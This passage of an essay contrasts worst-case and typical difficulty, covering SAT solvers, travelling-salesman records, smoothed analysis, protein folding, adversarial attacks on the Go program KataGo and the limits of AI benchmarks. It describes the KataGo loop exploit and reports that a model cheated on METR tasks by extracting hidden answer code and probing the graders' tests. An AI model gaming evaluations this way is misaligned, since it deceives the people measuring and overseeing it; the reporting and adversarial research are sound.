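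Measuring how solving time grows is more informative, because it compares formulas of the same kind. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a solver to check whether each of 766 hardware designs could go wrong within K steps, for every K from 1 to 100. Solving time grew linearly with K for 333 designs, faster than linearly but still polynomially for 268, and exponentially for 148. The other 17 fitted no clear pattern. Zhang and colleagues had switched off some of the solver's usual features, and a curve fitted to 100 sizes can't show what happens at much larger ones. But about a fifth of the designs do seem to show the exponential growth feared in the worst case.

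Modularity was high in both the easy and the hard designs, so it didn't separate them. Each formula is a chain of K linked copies of the same circuit, so a method that exploits treewidth would take time proportional to K for every design, though perhaps with an enormous constant factor. Treewidth therefore can't explain why CDCL solvers slow down so much more on some designs than on others.

Singh and colleagues propose a different explanation, that a successful solver works through a formula one part at a time and carries forward only a short summary of what it has found. They call a division of the formula into parts, together with the summaries, a proofdoor. They prove that if the summaries are small enough and the parts simple enough, there is a short proof that the formula has no solution, and an idealised solver can find that proof in polynomial time. Zhang and colleagues found small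 proofdoors for the designs that scaled linearly, and proofdoors that grew exponentially for those that scaled exponentially. When they scrambled easy formulas, the proofdoors became larger and the solver slowed down.

This is the most promising explanation so far, but it has only been tried on a narrow range of formulas, none of which has a solution. It also assumes an idealised solver that makes lucky guesses about which variable to try next. Deciding whether a formula has a small proofdoor is NP-hard, and an engineer usually still has to run the solver to find out whether a new formula is easy.

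### Travelling salesman records

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to solve it for 22 cities. That would be true only if the laptop checked every possible tour. There are more than 10³⁶⁷³⁰⁰ possible tours of the Korean bars, yet in March 2025 mathematicians at Waterloo and elsewhere finished proving that they had found the one with the shortest estimated walking time.

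Their proof works by finding a length that no tour can beat:

1. Relax the rules so that the salesman can use fractions of roads, such as half of one road and half of another. This turns the problem into a linear program, which computers can solve much more easily.
2. Every real tour is still allowed under the relaxed rules, so no real tour can be shorter than the best fractional one.
3. Add further rules that all real tours obey but the fractional solution breaks. This raises the lower bound.
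4. If progress stalls, pick a road and treat the tours that use it and the tours that don't as two separate problems.
5. Stop when the lower bound reaches the length of a known tour. That tour must be the shortest.

The shortest tour came from a heuristic. According to University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University took less than an hour after receiving the data to find a tour only 0.09% longer than the shortest, and he had the shortest itself by the next day. The whole project took three months and about 44 years of processor time, most of which went to proving that no shorter tour existed, a step unnecessary for someone who only wanted a good route.

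University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* dates the previous record for exact solutions, an 85,900-point problem from chip design, to 2005–06. The same research group has since found the shortest tour of 109,399 stars, according to University of Waterloo's *hyg109399*. It also solved a list of 119,614 stars, but that list splits into two separate problems. The 109,399 stars took about 128 days of processor time, whereas a tour of 49,687 British pubs took roughly 250 years, so the number of stops is a poor guide to how hard an instance is. For 250,000 stars, the same methods found a tour of 979,419 parsecs that is at most 4.2 parsecs longer than the shortest possible, and nobody knows whether a shorter one exists.

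Nearly optimal solutions have been found for much larger instances of the travelling salesman problem (TSP). The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* covers 1,904,711 cities and other inhabited places. The best known tour, found in October 2025, is about 7.5 million kilometres long. A lower bound from 2007 shows that it is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible tour. A tour of 1.33 billion stars is at most 0.38% longer than the shortest possible one.

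These successes depend partly on geography. If the distances between cities could be any numbers, no fast method could guarantee a tour even within 1,000 times the shortest length, unless P equals NP. If two cities were one kilometre apart when a direct railway linked them and a trillion kilometres apart otherwise, a tour within that limit would show whether a traveller could visit every city once using only the railway, which is an NP-complete question. Distances on a real map can't follow this pattern, because two cities that are both close to a third are also close to each other.

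### Adding a little noise

Linear programs like the ones in these proofs are one of the few cases where theorists have a general explanation for practical success. The constraints of a linear program define a many-sided solid with one dimension per variable, and if there is a best solution, at least one lies at a corner. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves along edges to better ones until it can't improve further. Klee and Minty's bad inputs are slightly squashed cubes on which a standard version of the method visits every corner, or about 10¹⁵ corners in 50 dimensions.

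Spielman and Teng's *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, which they first presented in 2001, introduced a measure that lies between the worst case and the average. Someone picks the worst possible input x, but chance then alters every number in it slightly before the method starts. The smoothed running time is

max over x of E[T(x + σg)],

where T is the running time, g is random noise, σ is the size of the noise and E is the average over the noise. If σ is 0, this is the ordinary worst case. If σ is very large, the noise swamps the original input, and the measure becomes an average over random inputs.

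Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time by this measure. It may still be slow on particular inputs, but these are rare even near the worst one. Klee and Minty's cubes need precisely chosen numbers, and changing them slightly at random usually creates a much shorter path.

Their first bound was polynomial but far too large to explain the method's performance in practice. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) gives it as σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶ for d variables and n constraints, leaving out a constant factor. With 10 variables, 100 constraints and σ = 0.1, this comes to 10²⁵⁷ steps, although the solid can't have more than about 17 trillion corners. Bach and Huiberts reduced the bound to σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) steps. For σ = 0.01 and d = 100, that is 1,000 times lower than the bound in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the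 Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method* (Huiberts, Lee and Zhang, 2022). Making the noise 100 times smaller raises the new bound only tenfold, and no simplex method can do much better than this.

Smoothed analysis partly answers the objection that an average requires someone to choose a distribution of instances. It assumes only that the numbers in each input contain some random error. Measured quantities usually do, but real linear programs also contain many exact zeros. For example, a product that uses no steel has a steel requirement of zero, with no random error.

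Noise also helps only when the answer to a slightly different question is still useful. A factory can use a production plan based on prices that are wrong by a tenth of a per cent. But changing the last digit of a large number completely changes its prime factors, so factoring an easier number nearby doesn't help someone factor the original.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. In one simplified model, the chain lies on a grid and some of its amino acids repel water. Finding the shape that brings the most water-repelling amino acids together is NP-hard.

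Naam, whose argument about self-improving machines appears in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, cited some cases of protein folding as examples of exponential difficulty. In October 2021, MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* still listed protein folding among the problems that would become more tractable if P equalled NP. By then, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had predicted the shapes of many natural proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments, without a proof that P equals NP. It had learned from more than 100,000 protein shapes determined by experiment. It also uses related proteins from other species, because positions in the chain that tend to change together are probably close to each other in the folded shape.

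AlphaFold didn't solve the NP-hard problem, because it can't guarantee finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain. It predicts the final shape but not how the chain folds into it. It is also less reliable for proteins that have few known relatives, switch between shapes or have no fixed shape.

Natural proteins are probably not the hard instances of the folding problem. A chain that took years to fold, or folded differently each time, would usually be useless to an organism, and natural selection would tend to remove it. Evolution has therefore favoured chains that fold reliably, often within seconds or minutes. Cells also don't always find the lowest-energy shape. Proteins called serpins, for example, work in a shape that isn't their most stable. The success of cells at folding proteins is therefore not evidence that nature solves NP-hard problems.

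This explains why natural proteins fold quickly, but not why a computer can predict the result. Some processes, such as good ciphers, are quick to run but hard to predict from examples. AlphaFold's success also depended on proteins having regularities that a neural network could learn from the available data.

### Hassabis's conjecture

Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, thinks such regularities are everywhere in nature. In his Nobel lecture, he conjectured that any pattern found in nature can be "efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on a non-quantum computer (Hassabis, 2024). The computer would do a vast amount of work in advance to build a good model, then use it to search for solutions in polynomial time.

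Hassabis gave one reason in an interview (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026). He argued that most natural things, such as cells, mountains and the orbits of planets, have a stable structure that has survived over time. He infers that they have some underlying pattern that a neural network can learn. The argument is plausible for proteins, which natural selection has shaped for billions of years, but weaker for turbulent water or earthquakes. Even where a stable structure exists, a network may not be able to learn it with the available data and computing time.

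If "nature" includes everything physical, then a secure cipher refutes the conjecture, because computers are physical and produce encrypted messages efficiently. Hassabis presumably means patterns that arise without human design. To refute that version, someone would have to find a natural process whose behaviour is as hard to learn as a cipher. Quantum systems are an obvious place to look, and Hassabis asks in his lecture which of them classical computers can model. A large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, which no known classical method can do. It would be strong evidence against his conjecture if someone proved that a classical computer able to model some natural material efficiently could also factor numbers quickly.

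A failed attempt to model something would not refute Hassabis's conjecture, since a better learning method might succeed. To make the conjecture testable, he would have to specify how accurate a model must be and how much data and time a computer may use. For example, a computer can predict next July's average temperature in Madrid fairly well, but not whether it will rain there on 14 July. Whether the weather counts as a pattern that computers can model efficiently depends on which of these predictions he requires.

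### Problems that people make hard on purpose

Cryptographers seem to have found problems that are hard on nearly every instance, as good codes require. Multiplying two 300-bit numbers involves 90,000 products of single bits, so a SAT formula for finding two such numbers with a given product needs only a few hundred thousand variables. Many industrial formulas are larger, but no known SAT solver comes close to solving this one when the two numbers are random primes. Multiplication alone doesn't make a formula hard. Singh and colleagues report that formulas for checking that x times y always equals y times x have short proofs, although researchers once conjectured otherwise.

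Good ciphers also remove the clues that heuristics rely on. Swapping a few stops in a nearly perfect tour produces another good tour, so a program can improve its answer step by step. But in a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces gibberish, so an attacker can't tell that she was close.

Complexity theorists don't know whether problems that are hard in this way exist. Impagliazzo, who imagined Heuristica, described five possible worlds, each consistent with what theorists have proved so far.

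| World | Problems in NP | Codes that rely on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Easy even in the worst case | Impossible |
| Heuristica | Hard in the worst case, easy on average | Impossible |
| Pessiland | Hard on average | Impossible, because nobody can create hard problems along with their solutions |
| Minicrypt | Hard on average | Possible between people who already share a key |
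| Cryptomania | Hard on average | Possible between strangers |

Most experts believe we live in Cryptomania, but even a proof that P and NP differ would leave the last four worlds possible. Knowing which world we live in wouldn't show whether planning delivery routes or designing chips is easy in practice. "Hard on average" means only that an efficient process, such as a program that creates random keys, might generate some distribution of hard instances. The instances that companies and engineers encounter could be easy in any of the five worlds.

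Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, added a sixth name, "Optiland", in an article for the January 2022 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. His 2021 post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, describes Optiland as a world where computers solve many of the toughest NP-complete problems in practice and yet cryptography survives. If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find the smallest circuit that fits a set of data and use it to make predictions. Fortnow argues that machine learning brings many of the same benefits, such as translation and face recognition, without finding the smallest circuit.

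In Optiland, many hard problems are solved in practice while cryptography stays secure. Both can be true because they involve different instances. Fortnow explains that cryptographers choose problems for their difficulty and test them thoroughly, while problems from nature or industry tend not to be the hardest cases. Optiland is therefore compatible with Cryptomania. There are exceptions to this tendency, since Zhang and colleagues' 148 exponential families came from checking hardware rather than from cryptography.

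## When opponents choose the inputs

Delivery routes are often easier than the worst case, partly because nobody designs them to make a route planner fail. But card thieves look for payments that a fraud detector will miss, and then make more of them. Critics argue that typical performance is the wrong standard for a system when someone profits from finding its failures.

The critics have a point, because an opponent can make a rare input common. Suppose a fraud detector misses only one pattern of spending, which occurs by chance once in a million purchases. If thieves discover the pattern and use it until it makes up 1% of all purchases, the detector will fail about 10,000 times as often, even though nobody has changed it, because the old failure rate was accurate only for the old distribution of purchases.

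### Random pivots and Yao's principle

Sorting programs are open to the same kind of attack. If a website uses a quicksort that always picks the first item as its pivot, an attacker can keep a processor fully occupied by sending the site a sorted list of a million items every eight minutes. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions the risk of such attacks. research!rsc's *Killing Quicksort* (2008) points out that most quicksort programs make no random choices, so they are fast only if the data is "random enough".

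Picking the pivot at random protects the program even from an attacker who has read its code. The usual average of about 2n ln n comparisons assumes that the list is in random order. With random pivots, the randomness comes from the program instead, so the average is the same for every list of n different items. A run can still be slow through bad luck, but according to lecture slides from Princeton, this is less likely than lightning striking the computer. According to the same slides, many textbook versions remain slow on lists with many equal items, whatever the pivot.

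In 1977, Andrew Yao proved a result about how much protection random choices can give. Let c(A, x) be the cost of running method A on input x, such as the number of comparisons. Yao's minimax principle is that

min over R of max over x of E[c(R, x)] = max over D of min over A of E[c(A, x)].

On the left, the designer picks a randomised method R, and an opponent who knows R, but not how its random choices will turn out, picks the input with the highest expected cost. On the right, the opponent picks a distribution D of inputs, and a designer who knows D picks the best method A that makes no random choices. The two costs are equal if there are finitely many inputs and methods, as when sorting lists of a fixed length.

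Three items to be sorted can be in six orders, and comparing any two items leaves three orders possible. A second comparison can single out at most one of those three, and telling the other two apart takes a third comparison. If all six orders are equally likely, every method therefore averages at least 2⅔ comparisons. Quicksort with a random pivot achieves this average on each order, because it needs two comparisons if it picks the middle item, which happens a third of the time, and three otherwise. If a method makes no random choices, an opponent who knows it can always give it an order that takes three.

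Half of the principle is easy to prove. A randomised method is a random choice among fixed methods. On the hardest distribution of inputs, each fixed method needs, on average, at least the amount on the right. A random choice among them therefore does too, and at least one input must require as much as the average. The other half follows from John von Neumann's theorem about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

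When all orders of a million items are equally likely, every method that sorts by comparing items averages at least about 18.5 million comparisons. So no randomised method can guarantee a lower expected number on every list. Quicksort with a random pivot averages about 25 million, which is at most about a third above the best possible guarantee.

The worst-case and distributional views thus coincide when an opponent chooses the distribution. Someone who rates systems by their expected score can still do so, but must use the distribution the opponent would pick, which may be nothing like the inputs the system ordinarily gets.

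### What the opponent can see

Yao's opponent has to choose the input before the method makes its random choices. *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) describes an opponent that can choose the input while the program runs. Standard sorting programs call a user-supplied function to compare two items. McIlroy's function leaves most of the values undecided and returns results that make each pivot smaller than almost everything else. These results are always consistent with some list.

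Choosing pivots at random does not protect quicksort from McIlroy's opponent. According to a comment in OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, quicksort with a random pivot needed 8,388,649 comparisons to sort 4,096 items against it, whereas the usual average-case formula gives about 68,000. Heapsort, which has a worst-case guarantee much like merge sort's, needed 48,233.

A system's safety depends on what its opponents can see and the resources they have to find its weaknesses. A weakness that would take a thousand years to find is much less worrying than one that would take an afternoon, even if both would do the same damage once found.

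### The attack on KataGo

The board game Go is a test of whether great skill makes weaknesses hard to find. Two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. KataGo, a program anyone can download, is even stronger.

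Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, knew that KataGo must have weaknesses, because perfect play is intractable. But they expected KataGo's training against itself to have exposed any that were easy to find. They trained an adversary program by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position, but had no access to the network's internal workings. It played early, weaker versions first, then stronger ones.

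The first adversary got KataGo to end games too soon, and won 99.9% of the time when KataGo didn't look ahead. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary, which exploited KataGo's misjudgment of large groups of stones that form a closed loop. It won 97% of its games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before it lost the looped group.

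The adversary plays badly. A novice on the research team beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page of the project's game records. But its trick is easy to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

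*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that such positions rarely occur in human games but are easy to create on purpose. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, estimates that large, vulnerable loops arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. Even if KataGo lost all of those games, ordinary opponents would hardly notice, but an opponent who knows the trick can try to create a loop in every game.

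### Attempts at a defence

In late 2022, Wu began adding positions with loops to KataGo's training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, showed that newly trained ones could still succeed. They tested three defences, each time letting the defending program examine 65,536 positions per move:

- Against a version of KataGo from May 2024, which had trained on loop positions, a new adversary won 56% of games.
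- The researchers put another version through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The last attacker won 42% of games, after using about a quarter as much computing power as the defender.
- They also built a program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's design was to blame. A new attacker won 78% of games against it.

The defences helped somewhat. The undefended KataGo had lost 82% of a small sample of games even when it examined a million positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that any fixed attack is easy to block. But attackers adapt, and most of their new attacks used loops of a slightly different shape. Wu explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that fights involving loops vary enormously, and that KataGo's own games include too few of them for it to learn them well.

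A mixed network described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) cut the known loop attack's average success rate from about 70% to 24%. That is a large improvement, but resisting a known attack is weak evidence that a network will resist a new one. For the same reason, the transformer models that KataGo was training in September 2026 may not remove the weakness.

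Two events in 2026 show the difference between playing well and exploiting a flaw. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. He had said beforehand that humans can't beat AI in an even game. In August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives no game records for this, but the claim matches what Pelrine had done.

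### A missing concept or a lack of robustness

Some people take these failures to show that KataGo never had a concept it seemed to have. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested that KataGo's network counts the empty points around a group roughly the way people along a bench might count free seats, each adding the seats next to her to a running total and passing it on. The last person on the bench gets the right answer, but if the people sit in a circle, the total comes round again and they count the same seats twice. The shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training put little pressure on the network to learn the correct but more complicated method.

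Wu supported this explanation by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. The error disappeared when he broke the loop, even with the other important features left in place. He was only a little over 70% confident in the general explanation, and the later attack on a transformer shows that KataGo's type of network can't be the whole cause. But the failures after further training also suggest that KataGo lacks a concept. Tseng and colleagues point out that amateurs easily learn to recognize loops, while KataGo still failed on variations after seeing many examples.

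Others see a lack of robustness, which people share. Arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines can make them look unequal, even to someone who understands length and has just measured them. Successful business people fall for confidence tricks. Shin lost the opening game of his match after KataGo made an unusual early move, but nobody concluded that he didn't understand Go. Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* as saying that the move may have been a one-point mistake but made a month of preparation useless.

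People may also seem more robust than they are because nobody can attack them as thoroughly as a program. One participant in the discussion with Wu imagined a simulated copy of Magnus Carlsen that an attacker could consult millions of times. The attacker might well find a way to beat the real Carlsen. Still, a person usually learns from being fooled. Shin won the next two games, whereas a frozen copy of KataGo will keep falling for the same trick.

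The evidence that KataGo lacks a concept is fairly strong, but that concept is only one of many that good play requires. Physicists were obviously intelligent during the two centuries when they had a slightly mistaken concept of motion. Their rule for adding speeds is almost exactly right for trains but badly wrong near the speed of light. KataGo's difficulty in learning about loops from examples counts more against its intelligence under definitions like Chollet's, which measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

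### Two separate questions

Whether a system is intelligent and whether people can rely on it under attack are different questions. Wu said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the research on these attacks, now calls the programs "typically superhuman". By contrast, a notebook with a good move for every position in noughts and crosses is unbeatable but not intelligent.

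Which question matters more depends on how the program is used. Someone who wants a practice partner can ignore a flaw that comes up in fewer than one game in 1,000, but the same flaw matters to a website that offers a prize for beating its program. Every player of a game as complex as Go has flaws, so the website learns more from how hard a flaw is to find than from the fact that one exists. Training the loop adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, which few hobbyists could afford. But once the researchers had published the games, other people could learn the trick without training anything.

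## What tests of AI systems show

The researchers who beat KataGo looked for games it would lose. Most people who test AI systems instead report how often a system succeeds on a fixed set of tasks. Some also rate each task's difficulty, and their results show how well the problems a system solves work as a practical measure of its intelligence.

### Rating tasks by how long people take

METR introduced the best-known measure of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It rates each task by the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

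1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark as passed or failed.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
3. An AI agent, meaning a language model with tools for working on a computer, attempts each task six times.
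4. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer, to the agent's successes and failures.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, the curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

A higher α means more success at every length, and β sets how much success falls each time the length doubles. At 50% success, the left side is 0, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the left side is about 1.39, which makes the horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). That factor is about 5 if β is 0.6 and about 11 if β is 0.4.

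A time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR's agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The table shows how much the pass mark matters. The figures for the original suite come from METR. The next three rows are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026. The last row gives METR's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview.

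| System and task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | about 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised suite | 4.9 h | 49 min | 6 |
| GPT-5.2, revised suite | 5.9 h | 66 min | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, revised suite | 12 h | 70 min | about 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, revised suite | at least 16 h | about 3 h | at least 5 |

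Measured by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate (its 50% time horizon), Claude Opus 4.6 looks twice as capable as GPT-5.2, but at an 80% success rate it looks hardly any better. The uncertainty is large enough that even the gap at 50% may be noise. Changing the set of test tasks nearly doubled Opus 4.5's 80% horizon but barely changed its 50% horizon. Someone who can check an agent's work and discard the failures may care most about the 50% horizon, while someone who has to rely on the result needs a success rate well above 80%.

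METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending Opus 4.5's curves to 99% gives a horizon of about 7 seconds on the original suite and about 46 seconds on the revised one. A time horizon is therefore little help in judging how a system performs when failures have to be very rare.

A 50% success rate can also reflect both gaps in ability and unreliability. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

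### Near the top of the scale

To place a system on this scale, METR needs both tasks the system passes and tasks it fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 at the time ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

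Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

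| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discarded them | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 h | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. Discarding the attempts left several informative long tasks with no data, so the interval for that row extends to more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the range the suite can measure.

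METR's usual rule is the most sensible one for measuring skill at software tasks. A model that finds the answer key has solved a problem, perhaps a hard one, but that is weak evidence that it could write the program for a customer who has no answer key. The score is still likely to be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

METR has since extended the scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Systems did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none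 of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus called it a flawed premise to rate a problem by how long people take to solve it. Human time doesn't always match how hard a problem is for a computer. Most people need many minutes to multiply two 20-digit numbers by hand, while a computer does it almost instantly. Human time might still be a good guide to difficulty within METR's task suite, and statisticians have checked whether it is.

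Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They instead let difficulty follow any smooth curve that never falls as human time increases, and fitted its shape to the data. They also allowed two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Their model was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting.

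Human time was a good guide to difficulty for AI overall, with one large exception between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range f is nearly flat, so tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lee gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, so most of that apparent gain falls in the flat region.

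The human times are uncertain too. Typically about four people attempted each task, and for 29% of tasks METR had to use an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The trend would be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

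A good measure of difficulty for METR's tasks may not suit other work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses limitations that METR had already listed: a program scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in very few. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including driving and using a computer. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

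Records of real work also show that success depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success rate varied more by kind of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

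Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that the 80% horizon for real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives estimates 41 and 33 times as long. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, and notes that an expert who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times faster than the outsiders METR pays. He also reads METR's 80% figure for Mythos Preview as four hours, not three.

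Naam is right that the benchmark greatly overstates how much work people can safely give an agent. His claim that progress is slow depends more on the 80% pass mark. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of tasks of two to four hours. By October, they had a higher success rate on tasks of four to eight hours. These aren't fixed tests, though, and researchers may have given the agents harder or easier work as the agents improved.

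*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on the everyday tasks of staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that led its index of general capability.

### Two mathematics tests and one model

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. Most of the problems are unpublished, but the people who wrote them know the answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved 6 of 48 problems in one run and 8 in two runs combined. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

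OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. If OpenAI had access to only those 28, a model that could solve only them would score at most 65% on a set of 43 problems, so access alone wouldn't explain Astra's result.

The same model did far worse on problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%.

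Astra's scores of 97.6% on one test and 3% on the other depend on how the problems were chosen, so they don't show that it is nearly perfect or nearly useless at mathematics. The Erdős test excluded every problem that people or machines had solved by August 2026. That left only problems that had survived many attempts, and a test built this way will always look hard for the systems of its day.

Results also depend on the budget. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of work. It can use Python, a computer algebra system and 476,000 mathematics papers, but not the internet. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month, and Epoch doesn't count these towards any model's score because they weren't produced under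 its rules. Existing methods could therefore solve some of the problems that Astra failed, though perhaps only with a different model or a much larger budget.

Weighting the conjectures equally also has an odd effect. Three of the 68 concern how many colours are needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. There is one conjecture for each possible answer, so a proof of one would quickly settle the other two. Together they account for 4.4% of the marks, more than Astra scored on the whole test.

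### One model with two memories

ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of the tests Chollet designed to measure how efficiently systems learn, consists of games without instructions. Players have to work out each game's rules and goal by trying things, and people can solve every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported a best AI score of about 0.5%. In September it published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

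The scores come from two harnesses, which are the software that shows a model the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer's models. The other used features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair score to compare with other models' scores.

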